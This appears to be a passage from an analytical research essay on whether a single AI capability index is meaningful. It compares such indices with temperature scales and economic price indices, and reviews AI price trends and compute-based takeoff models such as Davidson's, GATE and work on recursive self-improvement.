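Burnham thinks the "Claudiness" component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised data stronger evidence. This data includes reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. If practice on one kind of task improved all the others, developers would have less reason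 to buy environments for each industry. Burnham admits that they might buy them even if the training carried over very well.

The speed-up in AI progress that came with reasoning models is a rough natural experiment on whether gains in some skills transfer to others. It appeared on measures dominated by mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML, as we would expect if transfer were limited. But the WeirdML record is short, and changes in the tests may explain part of the speed-up on the other measures.

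By contrast, Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' averages on unfamiliar psychological tests closely followed their averages on ordinary benchmarks. This is evidence against completely separate skills, but it doesn't establish a single ability, because Thomson's bonds would also carry over to unfamiliar tests.

To test this, Krakauer removed the general factor from the scores in each period and checked which benchmarks were still correlated. He reasoned that groups of benchmarks that persisted across periods reflected how the models work, while groups that changed reflected which models happened to be in the sample. With four benchmarks, the correlations for four of the six pairs kept the same sign from one period to the next. With five benchmarks, the correlation between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the negative correlation between grade-school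 mathematics and GPQA Diamond hardly changed. He calls the result mixed, with a stable division between reasoning and routine execution but unstable correlations within each group.

The four-benchmark result is weaker than it seems. Of the twelve correlations, six in each period, ten were negative, largely because the general factor had been removed. With only two positive correlations, at least four of the six benchmark pairs had to have the same sign in both periods. Both periods also had very few models.

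In a direct experiment, researchers would use reinforcement learning to train three copies of one model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on legal work, with the same amount of computation for each. They would then test every copy on all three subjects. The gain in legal work from mathematics training, divided by the gain from legal training, would give the figure in the last column of the table above. Researchers would also need a copy trained on trivial tasks in the same format, because a model can gain points just by learning to use its time well or present its answers properly. The result might also depend on the stage of training. Learning from a huge range of text could improve everything together, while later reinforcement learning improved mostly what it covered. In that case, the world would become more contingent as developers spent more of their budgets on reinforcement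 learning.

### When spending priorities change

In the deep world, a forecaster mainly needs to know how much developers will spend in total and how much improvement the money will buy. In the contingent world, the forecaster also needs to know what they will spend it on. Burnham writes that every percentage point on every benchmark there "must be paid for". He expects capabilities to keep improving broadly, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying.

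In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a reliable statistical relationship can fail when policy changes, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. For years, unemployment in many countries had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government tries to keep unemployment down by letting prices rise faster, the benefit fades once workers and companies expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. In the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. The earlier relationship had depended on how people behaved under the old policy, so it was a poor guide to the effects of a new one.

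Developers' budgets could have the same effect on a capability index. Suppose an index averages five skills, including law and coding. A developer spends equally on all five, and each gains 10 points a year. A forecaster sees that legal skill has always risen at the same rate as the index and uses the index to predict it. The developer then moves the whole legal budget to coding. If gains are proportional to spending and nothing carries over between skills, coding now gains 20 points a year and law gains nothing. The forecaster can't detect this from the index, which still rises by 10 points a year, and after three years overestimates legal skill by 30 points.

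If there were a single general ability, moving the money would not have caused that harm. If gains transferred partly between skills, as in Thomson's account or mutualism, legal skill would have kept rising, but more slowly.

Forecasts can also change the behaviour they depend on. If a government applied stricter rules to models above a certain index score, developers would have a reason to shift their effort from skills that count towards the index to other skills. The index would then understate what their models could do, even if it had been accurate before the rule.

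Lucas proposed modeling the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what technology allows. For AI, that would mean estimating how much it costs to improve each skill and how far training in one improves the others, then combining those estimates with developers' likely spending. This requires far more data than extrapolating a trend. But it could forecast progress in a year when developers changed their priorities, which a correlation from earlier years can't do alone.

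An instrumentalist can still give reasons to expect the correlation to last. Customers want one model for many jobs, companies copy each other's successes, and most models learn from much the same text. None of these reasons requires a general ability, and forecasters can watch whether they continue to hold. Burnham notes that specialised models already exist, including OpenAI's Codex series for programming, though he thinks models that try to do everything still dominate. If the best systems for law, coding and science became separate products, the main reason for trusting a general index would disappear.

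### What measuring temperature required

Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, allows that a future theory may do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. The history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), gives some grounds for hope, because scientists made progress before they had the right theory.

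The scientists who developed thermometers faced a problem much like the one with the ECI's intervals. Early instruments could show only that one thing was hotter than another. Scientists then fixed two points, the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the distance between them into degrees. On a mercury thermometer, those degrees are equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking that means comparing its expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at the fixed points but not in between.

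In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which he could do without assuming that any liquid or gas expanded evenly. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass didn't always agree at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Lord Kelvin later used the theory of heat and work to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, and physicists used the theory to correct the gas thermometers. Scientists had used an imperfect measure to develop a theory, then used the theory to improve the measure, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

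AI researchers could copy Regnault's test now. They could divide the ECI's benchmarks into two sets with a similar mix of subjects, fit an index to each, and check whether both give the same relative gaps between models. If only one index showed progress speeding up in 2024, forecasters would know not to rely on that part of the scale. Matching gaps would show that the measure is consistent, but not that equal steps on it represent equal differences in capability. Regnault's air thermometers had the same limitation until Kelvin developed his theory.

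AI has no counterpart to that theory. Thermodynamics connected temperature to heat and work, which physicists could measure separately. Researchers can measure how accurately a model predicts text, but Lewis argues that nobody knows how to convert this into capability, and that the relationship is clearly not linear. The ECI has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but no evidence outside the fit shows that the steps between them are equal.

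Water didn't change in response to physicists' thermometers, but AI models and benchmarks change in response to each other. Developers train models for the tasks that benchmarks test, and benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the latest models. To have a fixed reference, researchers could run the same unchanged set of openly available models on every new benchmark, much as instrument makers used ice and steam to calibrate thermometers.

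## What do price indices and GDP show about useful aggregates?

Economists use aggregates without assuming that each one measures a single underlying property. A consumer price index averages the prices of things as different as bread, rent and haircuts. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the money value of what an economy produces, and statisticians use price indices to remove inflation and calculate "real" growth. Governments also plan around consumer price indices. In 1996, slightly under a third of US federal spending rose automatically with consumer prices, according to the Boskin Commission (1996), a panel of economists that reviewed the index for the Senate.

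Price indices and GDP are formative measures, meaning that they summarise prices and quantities rather than cause them. This suggests that an index of general AI capability can be defended without assuming that a general ability exists. The defence has limits even in economics, since The Economist's *The Trouble with GDP* calls GDP useful but "not truly fit" for any of its many purposes. How far the defence applies to AI depends on how economists build their aggregates.

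### Three inflation rates from one set of prices

Suppose households buy only bread and phones:

| | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Bought in year 1 | Bought in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Phones | 100 | 50 | 1 | 3 |

The Laspeyres index compares what the year 1 basket costs in each year:

(3 × 10 + 50 × 1) / (2 × 10 + 100 × 1) = 80/120 = 0.667

The Paasche index does the same for the year 2 basket:

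(3 × 10 + 50 × 3) / (2 × 10 + 100 × 3) = 180/320 = 0.563

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

√(0.667 × 0.563) = 0.612

Prices therefore fell by 33%, 44% or 39%, depending on the index, and all three figures are arithmetically correct. The Laspeyres index is calculated as if people kept buying the old basket, so it leaves out what they save by switching to goods that have become cheaper. As a result, it overstates rises in the cost of living and understates falls, as it does here. The Paasche index has the opposite bias.

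Economists prefer the Fisher index because it closely approximates a cost-of-living index, which compares the least a household would have to spend in each year to be equally well off. In the Boskin Commission's example of beef and chicken, prices rise by 20% using the old basket, 3% using the new basket and 11% using the Fisher index. The Törnqvist index, which has the same theoretical backing, gives 10%.

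The disagreement between the formulas also has limits. Each index is an average of the two price ratios, 1.5 for bread and 0.5 for phones, so it must lie between them. The gap between the first two indices follows from how purchases respond to prices:

Paasche / Laspeyres = 1 + cov(p, q) / (mean p × mean q)

Here p is a good's price ratio, q is its quantity ratio, and each good is weighted by its share of year 1 spending. In the example, the means of p and q are 0.667 and 2.667 and the covariance is −0.278, so the ratio is 0.844. The covariance is negative because people bought more of the good that became cheaper. If every price had changed by the same percentage, the covariance would be zero and all three formulas would agree.

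Capability indices can have a similar spread. In the earlier example of a changing benchmark mix, the index rose by 1.4 units a year with the older benchmarks' weights and by 2.2 with the newer benchmarks' weights. A forecaster could publish both figures as a range. For prices, economic theory gives a reason to expect the change in the cost of living to lie roughly between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures, provided tastes stay the same. No comparable theory places the true growth of general capability between 1.4 and 2.2, because nobody has defined that growth separately from the weights.

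### Chain-linking and chain drift

A fixed basket becomes outdated as people change what they buy. Many statisticians therefore use chain-linking, which means calculating an index for each pair of neighbouring years with up-to-date quantities and multiplying the results together. The first and last years don't need to have any goods in common as long as neighbouring years do, just as stitching can connect GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra through the models and benchmarks in between.

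But a chain can end up in the wrong place. Suppose that in year 3 bread and phones return to their year 1 prices. A direct comparison of year 3 with year 1 gives exactly 1, whatever the formula. The chained indices depend on what people buy:

| Purchases in year 3 | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche | Chained Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bread, 1 phone | 1.185 | 0.844 | 1.000 |
| 10 bread, no phones | 1.185 | 0.375 | 0.667 |

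In the second row, people stocked up on cheap phones in year 2 and don't need any in year 3. Even the Fisher index then shows prices a third lower in year 3 than in year 1, although every price is the same in both years. Economists call this chain drift, and it can build up if sales and stockpiling recur.

The ECI avoids this error because Epoch AI fits all the scores together instead of multiplying yearly links. As a result, its past values change with every refit, which can be inconvenient. But leaving past values uncorrected can do more harm. In the 1980s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) improved its treatment of housing costs without correcting earlier years, so the index that governed Social Security payments stayed 4.7% above a consistently calculated one. The Boskin Commission reports a Treasury estimate that this discrepancy alone had added $271 billion to the federal debt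 by 1996, including interest.

The commission recommended publishing two indices, a prompt monthly one and an annual one that statisticians would revise as they learned more. AI forecasters could do something similar. They could use the latest revision of a capability index to describe past AI progress, and keep a dated copy of each version for backtests and for any safety rule that refers to the index.

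### New goods and the price of light

Chain-linking doesn't solve the problem of new and improved goods. An index that compares only goods sold in both years misses any gain that comes with a new product. If a new bulb costs as much as the old one and gives twice the light, the price of light has halved, but neither bulb's price has changed.

The economist William Nordhaus avoided this problem by pricing light itself in lumen-hours, a unit that applies equally to wood fires, candles and electric bulbs. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* explains that 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood would produce 1,000 lumen-hours, as much as one modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. The Economist reports that Nordhaus found the price of light had risen three- to fivefold over the long run when measured by the usual method, but the price per lumen-hour had plummeted.

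Most goods have no unit like the lumen-hour to measure what they provide, so economists have to estimate how much quality has improved. The Boskin Commission concluded that the US consumer price index overstated the yearly rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. New products and better quality accounted for 0.6 points of this, consumers switching between goods for 0.4, and the spread of discount stores for 0.1. An error of 1.1 points a year adds up to 14% over twelve years. The US national accounts use parts of the same price data, so overestimating inflation also leads statisticians to underestimate real GDP growth.

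Later estimates are similar. Brent Moulton, who spent 32 years at US statistical agencies, put the overstatement at about 0.85 points some two decades later, according to Brookings' *Measuring inflation*. Robert Gordon, a member of the commission, concluded ten years afterwards in *The Boskin Commission Report* that the original figure should have been 1.2 or 1.3 points. He estimated that the index at the time he was writing overstated inflation by about 0.8 points, or 1.0 after allowing for new products and longer lives. Broda and Weinstein measured how products entered and left the market in a large sector of the US economy, and found that an index that accounted for these changes rose 0.8 points a year less than one with fixed goods.

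Economists disputed the commission's figures for quality much more than its other figures. Brookings' *Addressing the quality change issue in the consumer price index* describes the estimates of switching between goods as relatively uncontroversial, while several economists criticised those for quality and new goods. AI forecasters should expect at least as much disagreement, since nearly every model they compare is a new good.

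An index with a known bias can still be useful if the bias is steady. The Boskin Commission notes that if measured inflation goes from 3% to 5%, the true rate has probably gone from 2% to 4%, so the index gets the two-point increase right. Similarly, benchmarks that overstated progress by a constant amount each year wouldn't create a false acceleration. But a change in the bias could, so the arrival of many reasoning tests in 2024 makes that year's apparent speed-up hard to interpret.

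### What has happened to the price of AI?

AI services pose the same problem as light, and economists have begun to build price indices for them. In Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, the unit is a given score on a benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) each model used on a benchmark by the token prices of the time, then fitted:

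log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. The sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on OTIS Mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified the estimated factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

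Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best model costs ten times as much to run.

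The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7 in the lowest. So there is no single rate at which AI is getting cheaper, even on one benchmark. Part of the apparent growth in capability also comes from higher spending. Among good-value models, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after correcting for the cost of running the test.

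Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a general capability scale as the unit. He fitted it to 4,605 benchmark scores with a method similar to the ECI's, and combined it with 21,024 list prices. His index is "hedonic", meaning that it estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then holds quality constant:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects give the price trend for a model of fixed capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 they fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%). An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. The average price per token of the models on sale rose slightly, and the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models entering at similar prices. Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered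 the data.

| What the index follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| One model's own price per token | falls 7% |
| Price per token at a given capability | falls about 40% |
| Price of a given benchmark score, good-value models | falls 80–90% |
| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Price per completed task at a given capability | not established |

The rows come from different periods and samples, so they can't all be compared directly. Zhu also looked at the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Its price fell by about 37% a year with a threshold at the January 2025 median and 57% with a higher one, both well below 80%. Differences in how the two studies count tokens don't explain the gap, because Gundlach and colleagues included the cost of the extra tokens that newer models use per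 question, which should have made their estimate of the fall smaller.

The last row of the table matters most to a business that buys finished work rather than tokens. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a result for completed tasks, but he has withdrawn it. His three estimates are yearly log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval includes zero. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Quality-adjusted prices per token fell, but these data don't show whether prices per task followed a different trend.

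Zhu also tested how much his results depend on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on it. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which is what one would expect if some developers had trained on the questions, though there could be other reasons. He refitted the scale without those six. The models' order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price trend did:

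| How Zhu treats errors in estimated capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| The method he chose in advance | falls 40% a year | falls 29% |
| A standard statistical correction | falls 53% | falls 30% |
| No correction | falls 59% | falls 32% |

The difference between the two columns could be due to chance with the method he had chosen in advance, but it is too large for that with the other two methods. This is practical evidence for Lewis's distinction between the order of models and the distances between them. A customer choosing between two models could use either version of the scale, but a statistical office calculating inflation would get very different answers from the two.

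### When the weights don't matter

An aggregate is safest if every reasonable set of weights gives the same result. Economists have an exact condition for this in the composite commodity theorem, associated with John Hicks and Wassily Leontief. It applies to a group of goods whose prices always rise and fall by the same percentage. If good i cost p_i at the start, its price at time t is θ_t × p_i, with the same θ_t for every good in the group. A household that buys the quantities q_i then spends:

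Σ θ_t × p_i × q_i = θ_t × Σ p_i × q_i

The sum on the right is the amount bought, valued at the starting prices. The household's budget depends only on that amount and on θ_t, so economists can treat the whole group as one good with the price θ_t, even if the goods in it are not alike. If the prices of meat and shoes always changed by the same proportion, "meat and shoes" would work as a single commodity for studying how people divide their money between that group and everything else.

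Abilities resemble quantities more than prices, but a similar condition works for them. Suppose each ability follows the same path g(t), apart from its own starting point c_i and speed k_i:

ability i = c_i + k_i × g(t)

An index with weights w_i is then:

Σ w_i × c_i + (Σ w_i × k_i) × g(t)

Choosing different positive weights only shifts and stretches the index. If g(t) starts rising twice as fast in some year, so does every such index. Even if the abilities were unrelated and rose together only because developers spend steadily on all of them, a forecaster would need just one number, and the choice of weights would not affect the measured acceleration.

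The evidence suggests that AI doesn't meet this condition when it matters most. The arrival of reasoning models seems to have sped up progress in mathematics and software but not on WeirdML. If that difference is real, these abilities don't all improve along the same path.

The condition could still hold approximately over shorter periods, or within a group such as mathematics and programming. Forecasters can check this by recalculating an index with several very different sets of weights. If the trend hardly changes, they can use one number for that group and period; otherwise, they have to justify the weights.

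### Where the weights could come from

The weights in a consumer price index come from household spending. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys what people buy, so anyone who thinks phones count for too much can check what share of their budgets people spend on them. That share is also meaningful because it reflects what buyers gave up to pay for the phones.

A capability index has no such survey behind it. The ECI's weights depend on which benchmarks people write and run, and both designers and testers favour tasks that separate current models. A price index built this way could overstate inflation. Suppose half of spending goes on goods whose prices rise by 10% a year and half on goods whose prices don't change. Inflation is 5%, but if statisticians dropped every good whose price had stopped changing, they would report 10%.

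The comparison is slightly unfair to benchmark designers, because a price that has stopped changing is still useful for measuring inflation, whereas a saturated benchmark is of little use for measuring whether models are still improving. But the comparison does show why we can't assume that a capability index fits its purpose the way a price index does. The ECI's weights have to be justified by what the index predicts, such as time horizons, and a different mix of benchmarks might predict them better.

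Weighting models by usage can change an AI price index considerably. Zhu's main indices don't account for how many people use each listing. For 56 models, he had 2025 usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Their quality-adjusted price fell by about 86% a year without weights and 95% when he weighted each model by its share of tokens. The intervals are wide and overlap, but the comparison suggests that customers moved towards models whose prices for a given capability were falling faster.

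These weights apply to models, but a capability index would need weights for abilities or tasks. Some benchmarks already aim to measure economically valued work, including the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, and GDPval. Zhu had scores on these two for only twelve and eleven models, so they had little influence on his scale. He also cites a 2026 proposal by Makridis and Brynjolfsson to use benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality. That would put capability scores into official inflation figures, but it wouldn't settle how much weight each benchmark should get.

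A capability index could weight tasks by what customers spend on AI to do them, or by the wages employers pay people to do them. The choice could greatly affect how fast the index rises. Suppose coding accounts for half of all spending on AI but 5% of wages, and models gain 20 points a year in coding and 5 in everything else. The index rises by 12.5 points a year with spending weights and 5.75 with wage weights.

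Weights based on AI spending would be a poor guide to future automation, because customers don't pay for AI to do work it can't yet do. Those tasks would have no weight until models became good at them, much as new products enter a consumer price index late. Weights based on wages would include these tasks from the start, though researchers would need tests for many more occupations than they have now. But wages also respond to AI. If coding became so cheap that employers spent much less on programmers, an index with up-to-date weights would give coding less and less weight, even though it was the ability that had changed the economy most.

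## How do models of automation and AI takeoff use a single capability variable?

Models of AI automation treat capability as a single variable that causes other changes. When it rises, AI can do more kinds of work, research speeds up and the economy grows. This role is more demanding than that of GDP, which summarises what an economy has already produced.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being able to do some of people's mental work to all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures this period in years, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year.

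Actual use of AI may lag well behind its capability. In a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from 20% to 100% in this sense. If developers align AI with human intentions, he expects actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of tasks.

### From computing power to tasks

Developers measure training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so modellers combine the two into "effective compute":

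effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new algorithm needs only a tenth of the operations that an old one did, each operation counts as ten.

Effective compute measures inputs. To turn it into a measure of capability, the modeller assumes that each task has a threshold, the amount of effective compute needed to train an AI that can do it. In the model, AI automates tasks in order from the lowest threshold to the highest as effective compute rises.

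Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ effective FLOP and a certain task needs 10³⁰. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The time needed to cover a factor of 1,000 is:

log 1,000 / log 15 = 2.6 years

But if algorithms for this task improve by only a factor of 1.5 a year, its effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and the wait is 3.4 years. A model with one efficiency factor for all tasks can't represent this difference between tasks.

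A modeller can represent AI that is jagged compared with people by giving a low threshold to a task that people find hard. But the order in which tasks are automated is fixed in the model, so if one developer automates coding before legal work, another with the same effective compute can't do the reverse.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's capability variable is the effective compute in the largest training run. It grows when algorithms improve, computation gets cheaper, or developers spend more. His median guess is that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and his best guess is that 20% automation would take 10,000 times less. He interpolates between these two points to get the thresholds for other levels of automation. For example, if the share of tasks rises evenly with each power of ten, 10³⁴ FLOP would be enough for 60%.

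The length of takeoff is then roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson calculates it in several ways:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the work | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with different assumptions | 3 |

The simple version divides four powers of ten by an average speed of half a power of ten a year. The full model adds obstacles that slow human research, then lets AI take over some of the work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs. The outputs at each time step determine how much capital, computing power and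 automation is available at the next.

Capability in this model therefore affects its own growth. If Davidson has set the thresholds for research tasks too low, the model speeds up research too soon and automates every later task too early. He assumes that research on hardware and software is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so the model has separate lists of tasks for research and for the rest of the economy. The same capability number determines which tasks AI can do on both lists.

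The simulations give a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 12.5 years. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about the gap, which Davidson thinks could be anywhere from one to eight powers of ten.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, uses the same mechanism to simulate the whole economy. Its capability variable also counts the computation a model uses while working, known as inference, because a model that thinks for longer can do harder tasks:

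capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

Here m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2 and developers can use up to 100 times the normal amount of inference, a model trained with 10³⁰ effective FLOP is treated as if it had been trained with 10³¹. Training and inference have different costs, but only their combination determines which tasks AI can do.

Let C be this combined capability, T the level needed for full automation, and Δ the number of powers of ten between the start of large-scale automation and its completion. The share of tasks AI can automate, while C is in that range, is:

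share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ)

The starting share, f₀, is set so that the model's spending on computing matches actual spending. If f₀ is 10%, Δ is 4, and C is two powers of ten below T, AI can automate 55% of tasks.

For each automated task, *GATE* also calculates how many "digital workers" the available computing power can run. Their work raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research, which raise capability again. Effective compute thus affects the economy through both the range of tasks AI can do and the number of AI workers doing them.

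### Capability and the speed of research

Other modellers measure capability with a benchmark-based index instead of effective compute. The AI Futures Project, for instance, uses the ECI to forecast the leading developer's revenue.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a single capability variable to study how AI speeds up AI research. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. This loop sustains an acceleration if:

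return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, measuring capability as e^ECI. This figure comes from a regression of the ECI on the logarithm of training compute, so using it assumes that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way.

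The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. In this calibration, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 × ln 2). But ideas also become harder to find, so keeping the same pace then takes twice the research effort. The 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort on their own.

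Present evidence suggests that they don't. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, the return was:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by about 48% instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If so, the return would be even lower.

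But 9% is an average over 16 points, or more than a year of progress, and they expect the return to be rising. The average doesn't rule out that the whole gain came in the last eight points, in which case the recent return would be 0.17, just above the threshold.

The capability scale matters less here than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues point out that changing the unit of capability would change the second and third terms but not their product. If an ECI point were half as large, each point would add half as much research effort, but better algorithms would add twice as many points. In principle, a developer could skip the index and directly measure how much a doubling of algorithmic efficiency speeds up research. Outsiders use the ECI because they need something to connect evidence on research speed with evidence on algorithms, which come from different sources.

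| Model | Capability variable | What it affects directly | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | effective compute in the largest training run | share of tasks AI can do, in research and elsewhere | length of takeoff |
| GATE | effective compute, adjusted for inference | share of tasks AI can do | growth and investment |
| AI Futures Project | ECI | the leading developer's revenue | revenue forecast |
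| Cunningham and colleagues | e^ECI | research effort | whether progress keeps accelerating |

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the progress that larger training runs don't explain. Ho and colleagues did this with their benchmark scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

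Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The models in each family share the same algorithms and data, so b should be the same for all of them. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the best models over time and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

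e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because k is in an exponent, where a small change makes a large difference. The estimate is about 4 with the k from LLaMA 2 and about 20 with the k from LLaMA 3.1. Across all three families, the intervals run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a different result.

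The same uncertainty looks smaller in units of capability. At fixed training compute, better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, larger training runs add another 0.25 (0.168 × ln 4.5). The total is 0.55 units a year, which matches the rate at which the best models have improved. These figures suggest that algorithms account for slightly more than half of recent progress. The match isn't an independent check, because b is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain.

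Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they cite a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others of a threefold gain a year. For the whole of training, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5 in 2025, and Ho estimated 10 in 2026. A 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and others, separate from Gundlach's work on prices, found that progress in pretraining depended on the scale of the training run. The last column applies each rate to the earlier example, with physical compute growing fivefold a year:

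| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and Fogelson, small scale | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and Fogelson, frontier scale | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Ho and Besiroglu, pretraining | 3 | 2.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, all training | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | 6 | 2.0 |
| Ho, all training | 10 | 1.8 |

The range of 1 to 50 would give anything from 4.3 years down to 1.3. These estimates measure different things, so a forecaster can't simply average them. An estimate of progress in predicting text, for example, leaves out what developers have learned about training models to reason.

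The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is less sensitive to this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues combine threefold algorithmic progress with a strong effect of compute on the ECI (6.5), while the benchmark estimate combines sixfold progress with a weaker effect (a k of 0.168, which converts to about 4 on the ECI). Both imply that better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year, so in both cases the threshold is about 15% more research effort per point.

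The 7-point figure is still uncertain. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 capability units converts to about 2.4 to 12 ECI points a year, and the ends of that range give thresholds of 46% and 9%, respectively. The lowest threshold is almost equal to the estimated return of 9%.

### Do better algorithms help equally everywhere?

Effective compute multiplies chips by algorithms, so a tenfold improvement in either should count the same. Cunningham and colleagues say in an appendix that the results of Gundlach and Fogelson contradict this, because algorithms have improved mainly for large training runs. They compare the usual model with an extreme alternative, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is now training compute:

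usual model: C = A × T
alternative: C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000 in both models. If A and T both rise tenfold, capability is a million in both. But if only algorithms improve tenfold, capability rises to 100,000 in the usual model and stays at 10,000 in the alternative.

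The two are hard to tell apart using historical data, because chips and algorithms improved together. They differ most in the case that takeoff models are built to study, in which AI greatly speeds up research on algorithms while the supply of chips grows slowly. A more hopeful reading of the evidence is that developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. If chips became scarce, developers might look for algorithms that use them better.

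Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, but say they lack the data to test this. If k has changed over time, a single yearly rate can't describe algorithmic progress.

Gains may also differ by task, as they seem to have when reasoning models arrived. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with algorithms that researchers can check easily, such as those that make a model run faster, and less with new model designs. *GATE* adds that some improvements only make existing abilities cheaper, while others let AI do new tasks. Both kinds count as effective compute.

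These differences matter more for dating automation than for ranking models, because a task's own rate of progress determines when AI can do it.

### Why the slowest task matters

If tasks could replace each other in production, a slow one would do little harm, since the economy could do more of the others. Most automation models assume the opposite, that tasks are complements. A restaurant with a hundred times as many cooks and the same number of waiters won't serve a hundred times as many meals. *GATE* represents this with a constant-elasticity production function. For tasks of equal importance, it is:

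output = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

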